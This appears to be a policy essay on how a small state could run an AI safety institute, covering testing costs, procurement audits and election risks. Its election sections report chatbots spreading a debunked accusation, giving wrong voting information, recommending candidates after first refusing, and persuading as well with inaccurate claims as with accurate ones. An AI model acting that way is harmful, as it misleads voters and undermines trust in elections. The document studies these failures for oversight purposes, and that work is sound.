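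At £4 per million tokens, one attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens costs at most £200. A full test might have 78 tasks, the number of cyber tasks in part of AISI's analysis, with five attempts at each. Testing one model would then cost up to £78,000, nearly twice the small team's yearly computing budget. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would reduce the maximum to £3,900, but it could make a dangerous model look safe.

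Longer runs helped much less when an agent had no good way to check its own work. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model reached its best score within the usual limit. A small state's most useful tests are more like HealthBench than like hacking tests, so a low computing budget should distort their results less. Suppose a team asks a clinic's chatbot 500 questions in siSwati, five times each, at 2,000 tokens per question and answer. The computing costs about £20. If two people each spend three minutes on every answer, the grading takes 250 hours and costs £3,750, so for this kind of test the team should fund graders before computing.

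### What a team of five could do

| Function, from least to most demanding | What it needs | Could five people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising ministers | One or two people who can read technical results, with access to decision-makers | Yes |
| Tracking incidents | A duty on public bodies to report, a register and someone to follow up | Yes |
| Checking systems the government buys | A right to the supplier's documents and to records of results, plus a statistician | Yes, about four a year |
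| Testing public models in local languages | New questions, native speakers, subject experts and a programmer | Yes, in one or two subjects |
| Testing unreleased frontier models | Developers' consent, secure facilities, several kinds of specialist and a large computing budget | No |

A team of five, each working 220 days a year, has 1,100 days. Advice might take 250 and incidents 150. Four purchasing checks of 100 days each would take 400, and language tests 200, which leaves 100 for training and administration. If one person resigned, the team would lose 220 days and would probably have to drop the language tests or half of the purchasing checks.

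The advice can be urgent. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. A minister in a small state would have needed to know within hours which sites were at risk. The national cyber agency, if the country had one, might be the right body to answer. Incident work depends more on a legal duty to report than on engineers, as the Medicare breach in Australia showed.

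The team's most valuable work may be checking the AI systems the government buys. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of Robot Laura, a system that alerts Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be getting worse. The auditors used 2,874 records from one hospital, which included the system's predictions and what then happened to the patients. When the system flagged a patient aged 18 to 39, it was right for 68 per cent of men but only 39 per cent of women. It also missed younger women in danger more often than the auditors' limit allowed. The auditors recommended that the hospital warn its staff and that the developer adjust the alert threshold.

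A statistician with a laptop could repeat most of that analysis if the hospital kept the records. A public body has an advantage over outside researchers because a government can write access into the purchase contract. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, but could not get access and published its method and human rights findings instead. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend paying for the check out of the system's own budget. This would suit a small state because the money for checks would grow with the number of systems it bought.

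Local-language tests rank higher because a team has to create more of the material itself. They also have to be narrow. Five people might test whether the most popular chatbots give safe advice on medicines in siSwati, but they could not also cover law, farming and school exams in the same year. Companies update chatbots often, so the team would have to repeat the test.

### Free software, open models and borrowed staff

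The British institute gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations. A tester supplies a set of questions or tasks, a description of how the model should tackle them (for example, by answering directly or by using tools over several steps) and a way of scoring the results. Inspect sends the tasks to the model, records each step and calculates the scores. A team can run the same test on models from different companies, or on one it has installed itself. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) calls it an international reference point for AI evaluations.

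Inspect saves a small team months of programming and lets it reuse tests that others have written. Someone on the team must still know enough Python, its programming language, to adapt it. Inspect comes with no siSwati questions, and the team must decide what counts as a safe answer. It can use a second model as a grader, but in the international network's joint tests such graders were least reliable in languages like Telugu and Kiswahili. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Inspect would need sustained British government support to become a standard tool. A team that uses it therefore relies partly on British funding, though it could keep using the last published version.

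A team can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. It can download the model, test the same version repeatedly and keep sensitive data in the country. It can also test the model on its own and then inside a local product, to learn whether a fault comes from the model or from the company that adapted it. The largest models need expensive processors, so the budget includes rented ones. Most people in a small state probably use commercial chatbots, so good results from an open model reveal little about the risks they face.

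Companies sometimes offer free use of their models. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a $200 million partnership, including usage credits, for health, education and economic projects in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard warn that these projects will rely on one company for both the model and the benchmarks. A testing team that accepts credits from a developer should at least be free to use them on tests it designs itself and to publish the results.

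A six-month secondment to London or Singapore would teach an official how testers notice that a tool has failed, or that an agent could have done better with more time. But a small team would be without a fifth of its staff, and the official could come back with skills that a foreign employer would pay much more for. The British staff's non-disclosure agreements would probably cover visitors too, so the official might learn of a serious weakness and be unable to tell ministers at home. A secondment agreement should settle this before the official leaves.

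### Pooling in Africa

In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, a Brookings Institution brief, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) argue that African countries should start by working together because most would need a year or two to build national AI governance. They propose doing this through the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries, had initiated. The Council would first bring existing African experts into a temporary working group to agree on a regional position and represent the continent abroad. It would then set up a permanent task force to do research for governments and check whether AI systems in use meet its safety standards. As countries developed their own teams, they would use the task force to exchange methods.

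The Council could save time and money by building on existing centres, such as the ILINA Program or the Wits MIND Institute. This is more realistic for Eswatini than recruiting every specialist itself. Wiaterek and colleagues cite the finding that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism when a user asked in Zulu. Zulu is closely related to siSwati, so South African and Swazi testers could share much of the work on such tests.

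The brief contains no budget and names no government that would pay. In May 2025 the Council had not published an agenda, and Wiaterek and colleagues themselves expected it to concentrate on innovation and avoid heavy regulation. The Council's members might therefore be slow to pay for a body that reports faults in the systems they want to promote. The brief also treats Africa as excluded from the international network, although Kenya had joined six months earlier. A regional working group could help Kenya represent its neighbours, but only if Kenya was willing to share its seat.

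A country of 1.2 million people would have little influence over which languages and systems a regional team tested first, and it would still need someone at home who could act on the results.

### The case against small institutes

A small institute might repeat tests that bigger bodies have already run, and might take engineers from the country's central bank or cyber agency, which also need them. Its existence might reassure ministers that somebody had dealt with AI, even if it had never tested a system in use.

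Galdon Clavell and Magaard question the safety institute model. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and southern Asia over ten years, and no full audit from the Caribbean or sub-Saharan Africa. They blame a lack of funding rather than capacity. They argue that auditors appear where somebody pays for audits, and that development banks and foundations should make an independent check a condition of their money. They think safety institutes will not close the gap because none of them has the job of examining systems already in use. That is a fair description of most of the British institute's work, but it is too sweeping, since Singapore's institute tests products as people use them and Australia's mandate covers everyday harms.

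Their best evidence for the funding argument is 13 light assessments that their organisation, Eticas, carried out with the German development agency GIZ between 2022 and 2026. The subjects included a landslide warning system in Rwanda and a tool that estimates coffee harvests in Uganda, and the assessors found problems they could help to fix in every one. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call such work inexpensive but publish no prices. They also credit the low cost to several hundred earlier audits and assessments, which a new team would lack. Eticas sells audits, so it would gain from the rule they propose. These objections don't make the rule a bad one. But while the assessments show that an experienced foreign firm can do good work in Africa, they don't show that local auditors will follow. A country that needed four audits a year would hardly support its own audit firm.

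A small state could instead buy tests from abroad. The British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in 2024, 84 of them specialists. Officials would still have to decide what to ask for, provide the data and judge the results. This need for people who can interpret outside results is the usual argument for small states building some capacity of their own.

The reply is right that interpreting these results is difficult. AISI describes a model's cyber ability by the length of task it completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best recent models, it estimated about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. An official who saw only the first figure could badly underestimate the danger to a country's hospitals or power company.

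A Latin American government had a similar problem with a model that predicts which children are at risk. Its headline score of 0.94 out of 1 measured how well it ranked children by risk, though many readers would take it to mean that the model was right 94 per cent of the time. Only about three in 1,000 children experienced the event it predicted, so most of the ranking was easy. At its alert threshold, the model missed about one in four of the children it was meant to find. Eticas delivered these findings in March 2020, but the bodies that had commissioned the audit never released the report. A skilled reader in the ministry could have asked for the miss rate before buying the system.

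But a small state can employ people to read test results without founding an institute. Two people in a standards authority, a central bank or a cyber agency could do that, draft contract terms and hire auditors. At the local pay in the worked example, they would cost about £104,000 a year before office and travel costs, slightly more than Eswatini's share by national income. When UK officials founded the British institute, they argued more broadly that governments could make good AI policy only if they understood the technology better than they did then. That applies to small states too, but their officials can understand tests that others run.

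Some testing would still help the readers, because a person who has graded 500 chatbot answers knows how often two careful graders disagree and will be wary of a difference of two percentage points. So two readers should run at least one small test a year on a system their own government uses. A state could add the other three people later, once its ministries were buying enough AI to give a statistician steady work.

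## Election-related AI risks and the limits of an institute's remit

A government with a small team of AI specialists will want their help at election time. But most countries already have an electoral commission to run or supervise elections, and voters trust its decisions partly because ministers do not control it. An AI safety institute usually sits inside a ministry. How far its remit should extend into elections depends on the risk. Faked recordings of candidates, automated persuasion, wrong voting information from chatbots and cyberattacks on electoral systems call for different skills, and other authorities already deal with most of these risks.

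### Faked recordings

Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a recording spread online in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The recording was fake, and he had little chance to respond because Slovak law restricts campaigning just before an election. His party came second, though nobody has shown that the recording changed the result.

Joash Amupitan, the chair of Nigeria's electoral commission, cited this case in November 2026, two months before Nigeria was due to vote. He warned that deepfakes (realistic recordings made or altered with AI) could appear on the eve of the vote, when journalists have little time to check them and candidates have little time to reply (Ajayi, *2027*, 2026). The commission also feared a fake announcement that the election had been postponed.

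Chatbots can spread such fakes further. In October 2026 the news agency AFP debunked a clip, probably altered with AI, that made an unfounded accusation of sexual misconduct against a Senate candidate in Texas. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a disinformation watchdog, asked about it. When AFP tried the tools later, after fact-checkers had widely debunked the clip, they cited the fact-checkers. The companies said their systems had caught up as more reporting appeared, but there is little time for that when a fake comes out three days before a vote.

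Chatbots are also poor at detecting fakes. MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026) reports that most of the chatbots tested by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, had trouble telling whether AI had made an image. Specialised detection tools probably do better, but messaging apps compress recordings, which removes some of the traces these tools look for.

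The evidence from Africa is thinner. Segun and colleagues write that altered audio clips and social media bots worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite only a BBC report on false claims about academic qualifications.

### Automated persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from the British institute and the University of Oxford. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Participants were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

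The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
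| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They replied with 294 words on average in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

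In the fourth experiment, participants decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to a children's charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the researchers contacted participants again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to almost nothing. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation. Fading matters less to a campaign that reaches people in the last week, because the effect only has to last until they vote.

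The experiments do not show that AI can swing an election. They covered policies, not parties or candidates, and the participants were paid volunteers who chatted for a median of 14 minutes, more time than most voters would give a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues add that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. Still, they tested the AI against capable people under the same conditions, which makes their comparison stronger than most earlier ones.

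Companies have found people using chatbots to write political messages, though on a smaller scale. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments around Ghana's presidential election. Murumba, in *AI-fuelled campaigns*, reports that Anthropic identified an operation in Kenya that mass-produced political posts with Claude. Neither case is evidence that the posts changed votes.

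Disclosure rules might help if they cover a chatbot's intent to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them reduces its effect. The chatbots in that experiment made about as many claims, with about the same accuracy, in every group, so weaker arguments probably do not explain the reduction. An institute could repeat such a test in a local language before a legislature decides what labels should say.

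### Wrong answers about voting

Chatbots' mistakes about voting are easier to measure because the correct answers are public. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models voters' practical questions about elections in ten American states, in English and Spanish. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) compared the answers with official information and found that only 71 per cent of the English answers and 55 per cent of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 89 per cent in English, while Meta's Muse Spark scored 61 per cent and twice gave the wrong date for the election.

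These figures probably overstate the risk to a typical American voter, because the researchers chose states with changing rules or past controversies. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through a developer interface, which may lack the safeguards of the public product. The gap between languages matters more to a small state. If chatbots do much worse in Spanish, they may do worse still in siSwati or Haitian Creole.

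Other tests in 2025 and 2026 produced very different error rates, mostly because they counted different things. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American non-profit States United, found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google in early 2026, compared with an error rate of 7 to 8 per cent a few months before. But many answers were incomplete. ChatGPT left out candidates in 89 per cent of its answers about races for governor, and mentioned the state's official election site in only 39 per cent of all its answers.

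NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a study of seven chatbots by Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive in the developers' interface, but IFPG said it had compared the interface with the website and found similar results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a further test by Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates models.

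| Test | What counted as an error | Share of answers with errors |
|---|---|---|
| States United, January–February 2026 | A claim that official sources contradicted | 0% |
| ISD, June 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate information about voting | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
| IFPG, October 2026 | Outdated or inaccurate information about voting | 13.9%, including 5.9% that could mislead a voter |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
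| Forum AI, May 2026 | At least one factual error in an answer about elections | Nearly 36% |

In early 2024, a workshop of election officials and researchers rated more than half of chatbots' answers as inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024). Chatbots have probably improved since then, but the tests differ too much to measure by how much.

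Chatbots also recommend candidates. When NPR's reporters posed as voters in a hurry, Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI refused at first but gave lists of candidates after two or three requests. Gemini did not give a list. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026) reports that the campaign group Ekō found four major chatbots giving false information and recommending candidates before Brazil's 2026 elections, in breach of electoral law. This entry in the OECD's incident database is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than NPR's tests.

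### Attacks on electoral systems

Attackers entered the systems of Britain's Electoral Commission in August 2021, and the commission did not notice until October 2022. They had access to copies of electoral registers containing the names and addresses of tens of millions of voters. The data protection regulator later reprimanded the commission for failing to install security updates. The attack did not affect any result, because British voters mark paper ballots and people count them by hand.

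The attackers did not need AI, and there seems to be no well-documented case of an AI system disrupting an election by hacking. But the danger is growing. The British institute found in April 2026 that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks in simulation, and a small electoral commission may have such a network. Basic precautions, such as installing updates and keeping a paper record of votes, would protect the commission from both human and AI attackers. A cyber agency can advise on these precautions, and an institute can help by telling that agency when new models can do things that older ones could not.

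### What the law covers

In October 2024, Singapore passed a law banning digitally manipulated online election content that realistically shows candidates saying or doing things they never said or did. The ban runs from the formal call of an election until polls close. It applies even to fakes that flatter the candidate, but not to private conversations. The returning officer, who is in charge of the election, can order people and platforms to remove such content. A platform that refuses may be fined up to S$1 million.

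A candidate who complains must declare that the content is false, and can be fined or lose the seat for lying. The law therefore depends less on detection software, because the candidate, who knows best whether a speech took place, is responsible for the answer. But the office that runs Singapore's elections is part of the Prime Minister's Office, so a country with less trust in its government might want a more independent body to give the orders.

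Since January 2024, South Korea has banned campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before an election if people could mistake them for real recordings. Outside that period, campaigners must label them. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison. The National Election Commission, which is independent of the government under the constitution, monitors for violations. The ban catches more deepfakes than Singapore's, which lasts only a few weeks, but it also restricts more speech.

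Britain had no specific ban on election deepfakes in 2025. A 1983 act makes it an offence to publish false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, but the police and the courts usually enforce it too slowly to help before polling day. The Electoral Commission regulates campaign spending and does not judge whether campaign claims are true. Rough noted that the government had still not used its new power to make AI safety rules in October 2026.

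Canadian law also relies on general offences, such as making certain false statements about candidates and impersonating candidates or election officials. The Commissioner of Canada Elections investigates breaches. In November 2024 the chief electoral officer, who runs federal elections, asked Parliament to make the law cover deepfakes explicitly.

Kenya votes in August 2027. On 12 October 2026 a government committee under Musalia Mudavadi, the prime cabinet secretary, told agencies to have deepfake detection tools ready six months before the vote, along with a tested procedure for investigating suspected fakes and announcing the results. Radio Generation's *Government sets deadline for election deepfake detection as 2027 polls near* (2026) quotes the committee as calling deepfakes and synthetic audio "the primary threat vector for 2027". The report mentions no role in this work for the planned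 Kenya AI Safety Institute.

The committee also divided responsibility for cyber defence. The Independent Electoral and Boundaries Commission (IEBC) protects its own systems, and a separate operations centre watches for threats from outside them. This division seems sensible, but the deepfake plan leaves open who announces that a recording is fake. Opposition supporters would have reason to doubt an announcement from a committee chaired by a senior minister.

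The IEBC is a better choice. It insists that the constitution gives it alone the duty of running elections, according to Radio Generation's *IEBC warns politicians against ‘reckless’ claims targeting 2027 vote integrity*. It is setting up a desk to counter disinformation and wants to work with platforms and media regulators to remove harmful content, allAfrica reports. It will need to act early, because disinformation also spreads between general elections. The IEBC describes it as relentless even after 32 successful by-elections, according to Kimaiyo in *IEBC warns misinformation and disinformation could undermine 2027 polls*. But the IEBC's code of conduct for campaigners was not yet in force when it made its statement, because nobody had formally declared the 2027 election.

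The table shows who now deals with each risk in these countries and what an institute could add.

| Risk | Who deals with it now | What an institute could add |
|---|---|---|
| Faked recordings | Returning officer (Singapore), election commission (South Korea), police and courts (Britain), elections commissioner (Canada) | Error rates of detection tools on local voices |
| Automated persuasion | Developers that ban accounts; rarely any public body | Measurements of how persuasive new models are |
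| Wrong voting information | Commissions publish the rules, developers correct chatbots, and non-profits test them | Regular tests in local languages |
| Cyberattacks | Commissions for their own systems, cyber agencies for wider threats | Warnings about new attack skills |

Responsibility for persuasion and chatbot errors is the least clear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published election policies for their chatbots before the American midterms. Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes Grok, did not, and Meta's policy left out its chatbot, according to NPR.

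### Whether institutes monitor elections

Galdon Clavell and Magaard say that safety institutes are designed to monitor election interference, along with biological and cyber risks and loss of control. They cite no founding document for the election claim. The claim is also in tension with their complaint that no institute has a mandate to monitor systems already in use, since people who use AI to interfere in an election are using such systems.

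The British institute did not name elections among the four risk areas it set out in 2024. The closest subject in accounts of the early institutes is disinformation. According to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, the American institute planned standards for labelling the origin of content, and the Japanese institute explored tools against disinformation. This interest has since weakened in places. The British institute's change of name in 2025 took civil society concerns out of its scope, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

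The British institute funded the persuasion study, which bears directly on politics. But the study measured what models can do and did not monitor any campaign. An institute's remit could likewise include testing models but exclude monitoring campaigns.

### A bounded remit

A law or ministerial decision setting up a small institute could give it three tasks related to elections:

- measure what AI systems can do, including how well they persuade, answer voting questions and imitate local voices
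- advise the electoral commission when the commission asks
- publish its methods and error rates.

The same text should say that the institute does not decide whether content is lawful, true or fit to publish, and does not assess candidates or parties. These decisions need more than technical skill. An institute may be able to estimate whether software made a recording, but that is not enough to judge whether the recording misleads, because a fake can be obvious satire and a genuine recording can be cut in a way that changes its meaning. Electoral law gives these judgements to bodies that hear both sides and whose decisions people can challenge in court.

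The first task could include standard tests of persuasion, which *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) recommends for developers. The paper also proposes an "AI Influence Observatory" that would publish data on incidents. An institute in a ministry should leave that job to a more independent body, because an observatory would have to decide which political messages counted as manipulation.

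An institute should also limit what it publishes. Hackenburg and colleagues released their measurements but not most of the conversations, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect to train a more persuasive model. An institute that tested voice cloning should likewise publish error rates without explaining how to beat the detector.

Testing chatbots' answers to questions about voting would be the cheapest and most useful of these tasks. The commission could supply 30 common questions with the correct answers, and the institute could put them to six chatbots in two languages, five times each. If two people each spent three minutes on every one of the 1,800 answers, the grading would take 180 hours and cost £2,700 at £15 an hour. The commission could then publish corrections to the worst mistakes on its own website, which chatbots often consult, and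 ask the developers to fix them.

The remit also needs rules for how the institute works during a campaign:

- **Timing.** It should publish chatbot tests at least two months before the vote, while developers can still correct mistakes. From the close of nominations until the result, it should give new findings to the commission and let the commission decide what to make public. Warnings about security flaws should go straight to the owner of the system at any time.
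- **Referral.** It should pass complaints about content to the commission, suspected crimes to the police and attacks to the cyber agency, and keep a dated record of each. The receiving body should have to reply within a day during a campaign. Services Australia did not see OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach until the following afternoon, which would be a serious delay on the eve of a vote.
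- **Ministerial instruction.** Ministers could set the institute's budget and general priorities, but not order, delay or see its election work before the commission did. The institute should log any attempt and publish the log after the vote.
- **Foreign funding.** No foreign government, political group or AI company should pay for its election work, even if a donor pays for other projects.

The last rule costs little, because even a state that could not afford an institute could pay £2,700 for graders. It also removes an easy opportunity to allege foreign influence. An EU programme supported Nigeria's summit on foreign manipulation of elections, where Amupitan spoke. Nothing suggests that the EU influenced it, but a losing party could claim that it did.

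Domestic money can cause the same suspicion. During the dispute that led the IEBC to assert its exclusive mandate, a Kenyan deputy governor said of his political side, "We are the ones paying the IEBC." An institute inside a ministry would be even easier to portray as a government tool. The remit cannot prevent this suspicion, but the institute can respond by pointing to a public log and published methods.

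### A recording three days before the vote

A hypothetical country of 1.2 million people has an AI safety institute with five staff and holds an election on a Sunday. On the Thursday evening before the vote, a one-minute recording spreads through messaging apps in which an opposition leader seems to promise a mining company a licence in return for money. She says it is fake.

She complains to the electoral commission, which asks her to sign a declaration, as Singapore does. The commission then asks the institute in writing whether the recording shows signs of AI generation or editing, and how sure the institute can be. The commission does not ask whether the recording is illegal or whether voters should believe her.

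On Friday morning the institute's staff stop all other work and look for the earliest copy of the recording they can find, because a recording may lose detail each time someone forwards it. One person compares the voice with samples the institute collected from every party before the campaign. Another runs detection tools, and a third checks whether public voice-cloning software can produce the local language convincingly. The fourth sends the file to a foreign laboratory under an agreement made months earlier, and the fifth keeps the records and speaks to the commission.

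The tools will probably not settle the matter. Suppose earlier tests showed that they catch 80 per cent of fakes in the local language but also flag 15 per cent of genuine recordings. If the commission initially thought the recording was equally likely to be fake or genuine, a positive result would raise the chance that it is fake to about 84 per cent, and a negative result would lower it to about 19 per cent. If the commission then flatly announced that the recording was fake or genuine, it would have roughly a one in six or one in five chance of being wrong, in a matter that could decide an election.

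Other evidence may be stronger. The candidate's diary might show that she was abroad when the recording was supposedly made, or the first account to post it might be only a day old. The police, journalists and the commission's own staff can find such evidence at least as well as AI specialists.

The institute delivers one page on Saturday morning with its findings and their error rates, and the commission decides what to say. It might announce that the candidate has declared the recording false and that tests support this but are not conclusive. If campaigning has already stopped, this may be the only official statement voters hear before polling. Where a law like Singapore's applies, the commission could also order the removal of public posts, although private messages would remain.

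The procedure has to work equally well if the recording is real. A candidate can call a genuine recording a deepfake, and voters who have heard many warnings about AI may believe her. The commission should therefore promise before the campaign to publish the result of any test it requests, whichever side it helps.

If a minister telephones the institute's director on a Friday afternoon and asks her to hold the report until Monday, the remit requires her to refuse and log the call. Refusing takes courage in an office of five people, and the rule will work better if the law also protects her from dismissal during the campaign.

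If the recording had instead falsely announced that the vote was postponed, as Nigeria's commission fears could happen, the institute would have had nothing to do. The commission knows whether it has postponed the vote and can deny the story within minutes, though the denial only works if voters already know where to look for its announcements.

### If nobody else has the skills

One objection is that this division of work suits a country with a well-staffed electoral commission. In a small state, the commission may have one computer technician, the police may never have examined a deepfake, and the institute's five staff may be the only people in the country who understand the evidence. If the institute can only answer questions, the commission might not know what to ask, and voters could be left without a reliable answer.

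The objection is a good reason for the institute to help, and the remit allows this. Before the campaign, the institute can train the commission's staff, draft standard questions with them and lend them a specialist who works under the commission's direction until the result. The commission would still sign the announcement.

The institute may also lack the skills to examine audio recordings. Staff who test chatbots have not necessarily learned to do this, and a small state cannot keep a forensic expert on staff for one recording every few years. A prior agreement with a foreign laboratory or a neighbouring country's election commission would help more than giving the institute wider powers.

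A commission that most voters distrust is a harder problem. If the government controls it, the commission might never ask about a recording that hurts the opposition. Letting the institute publish its own verdict is unlikely to help, because a government that controls its electoral commission can probably control five ministry employees too, and voters would have little reason to trust them more. It would be better to let any candidate apply to a court for the institute's analysis, on the same terms as the commission, and to let universities and journalists use the institute's published methods to run their own tests.
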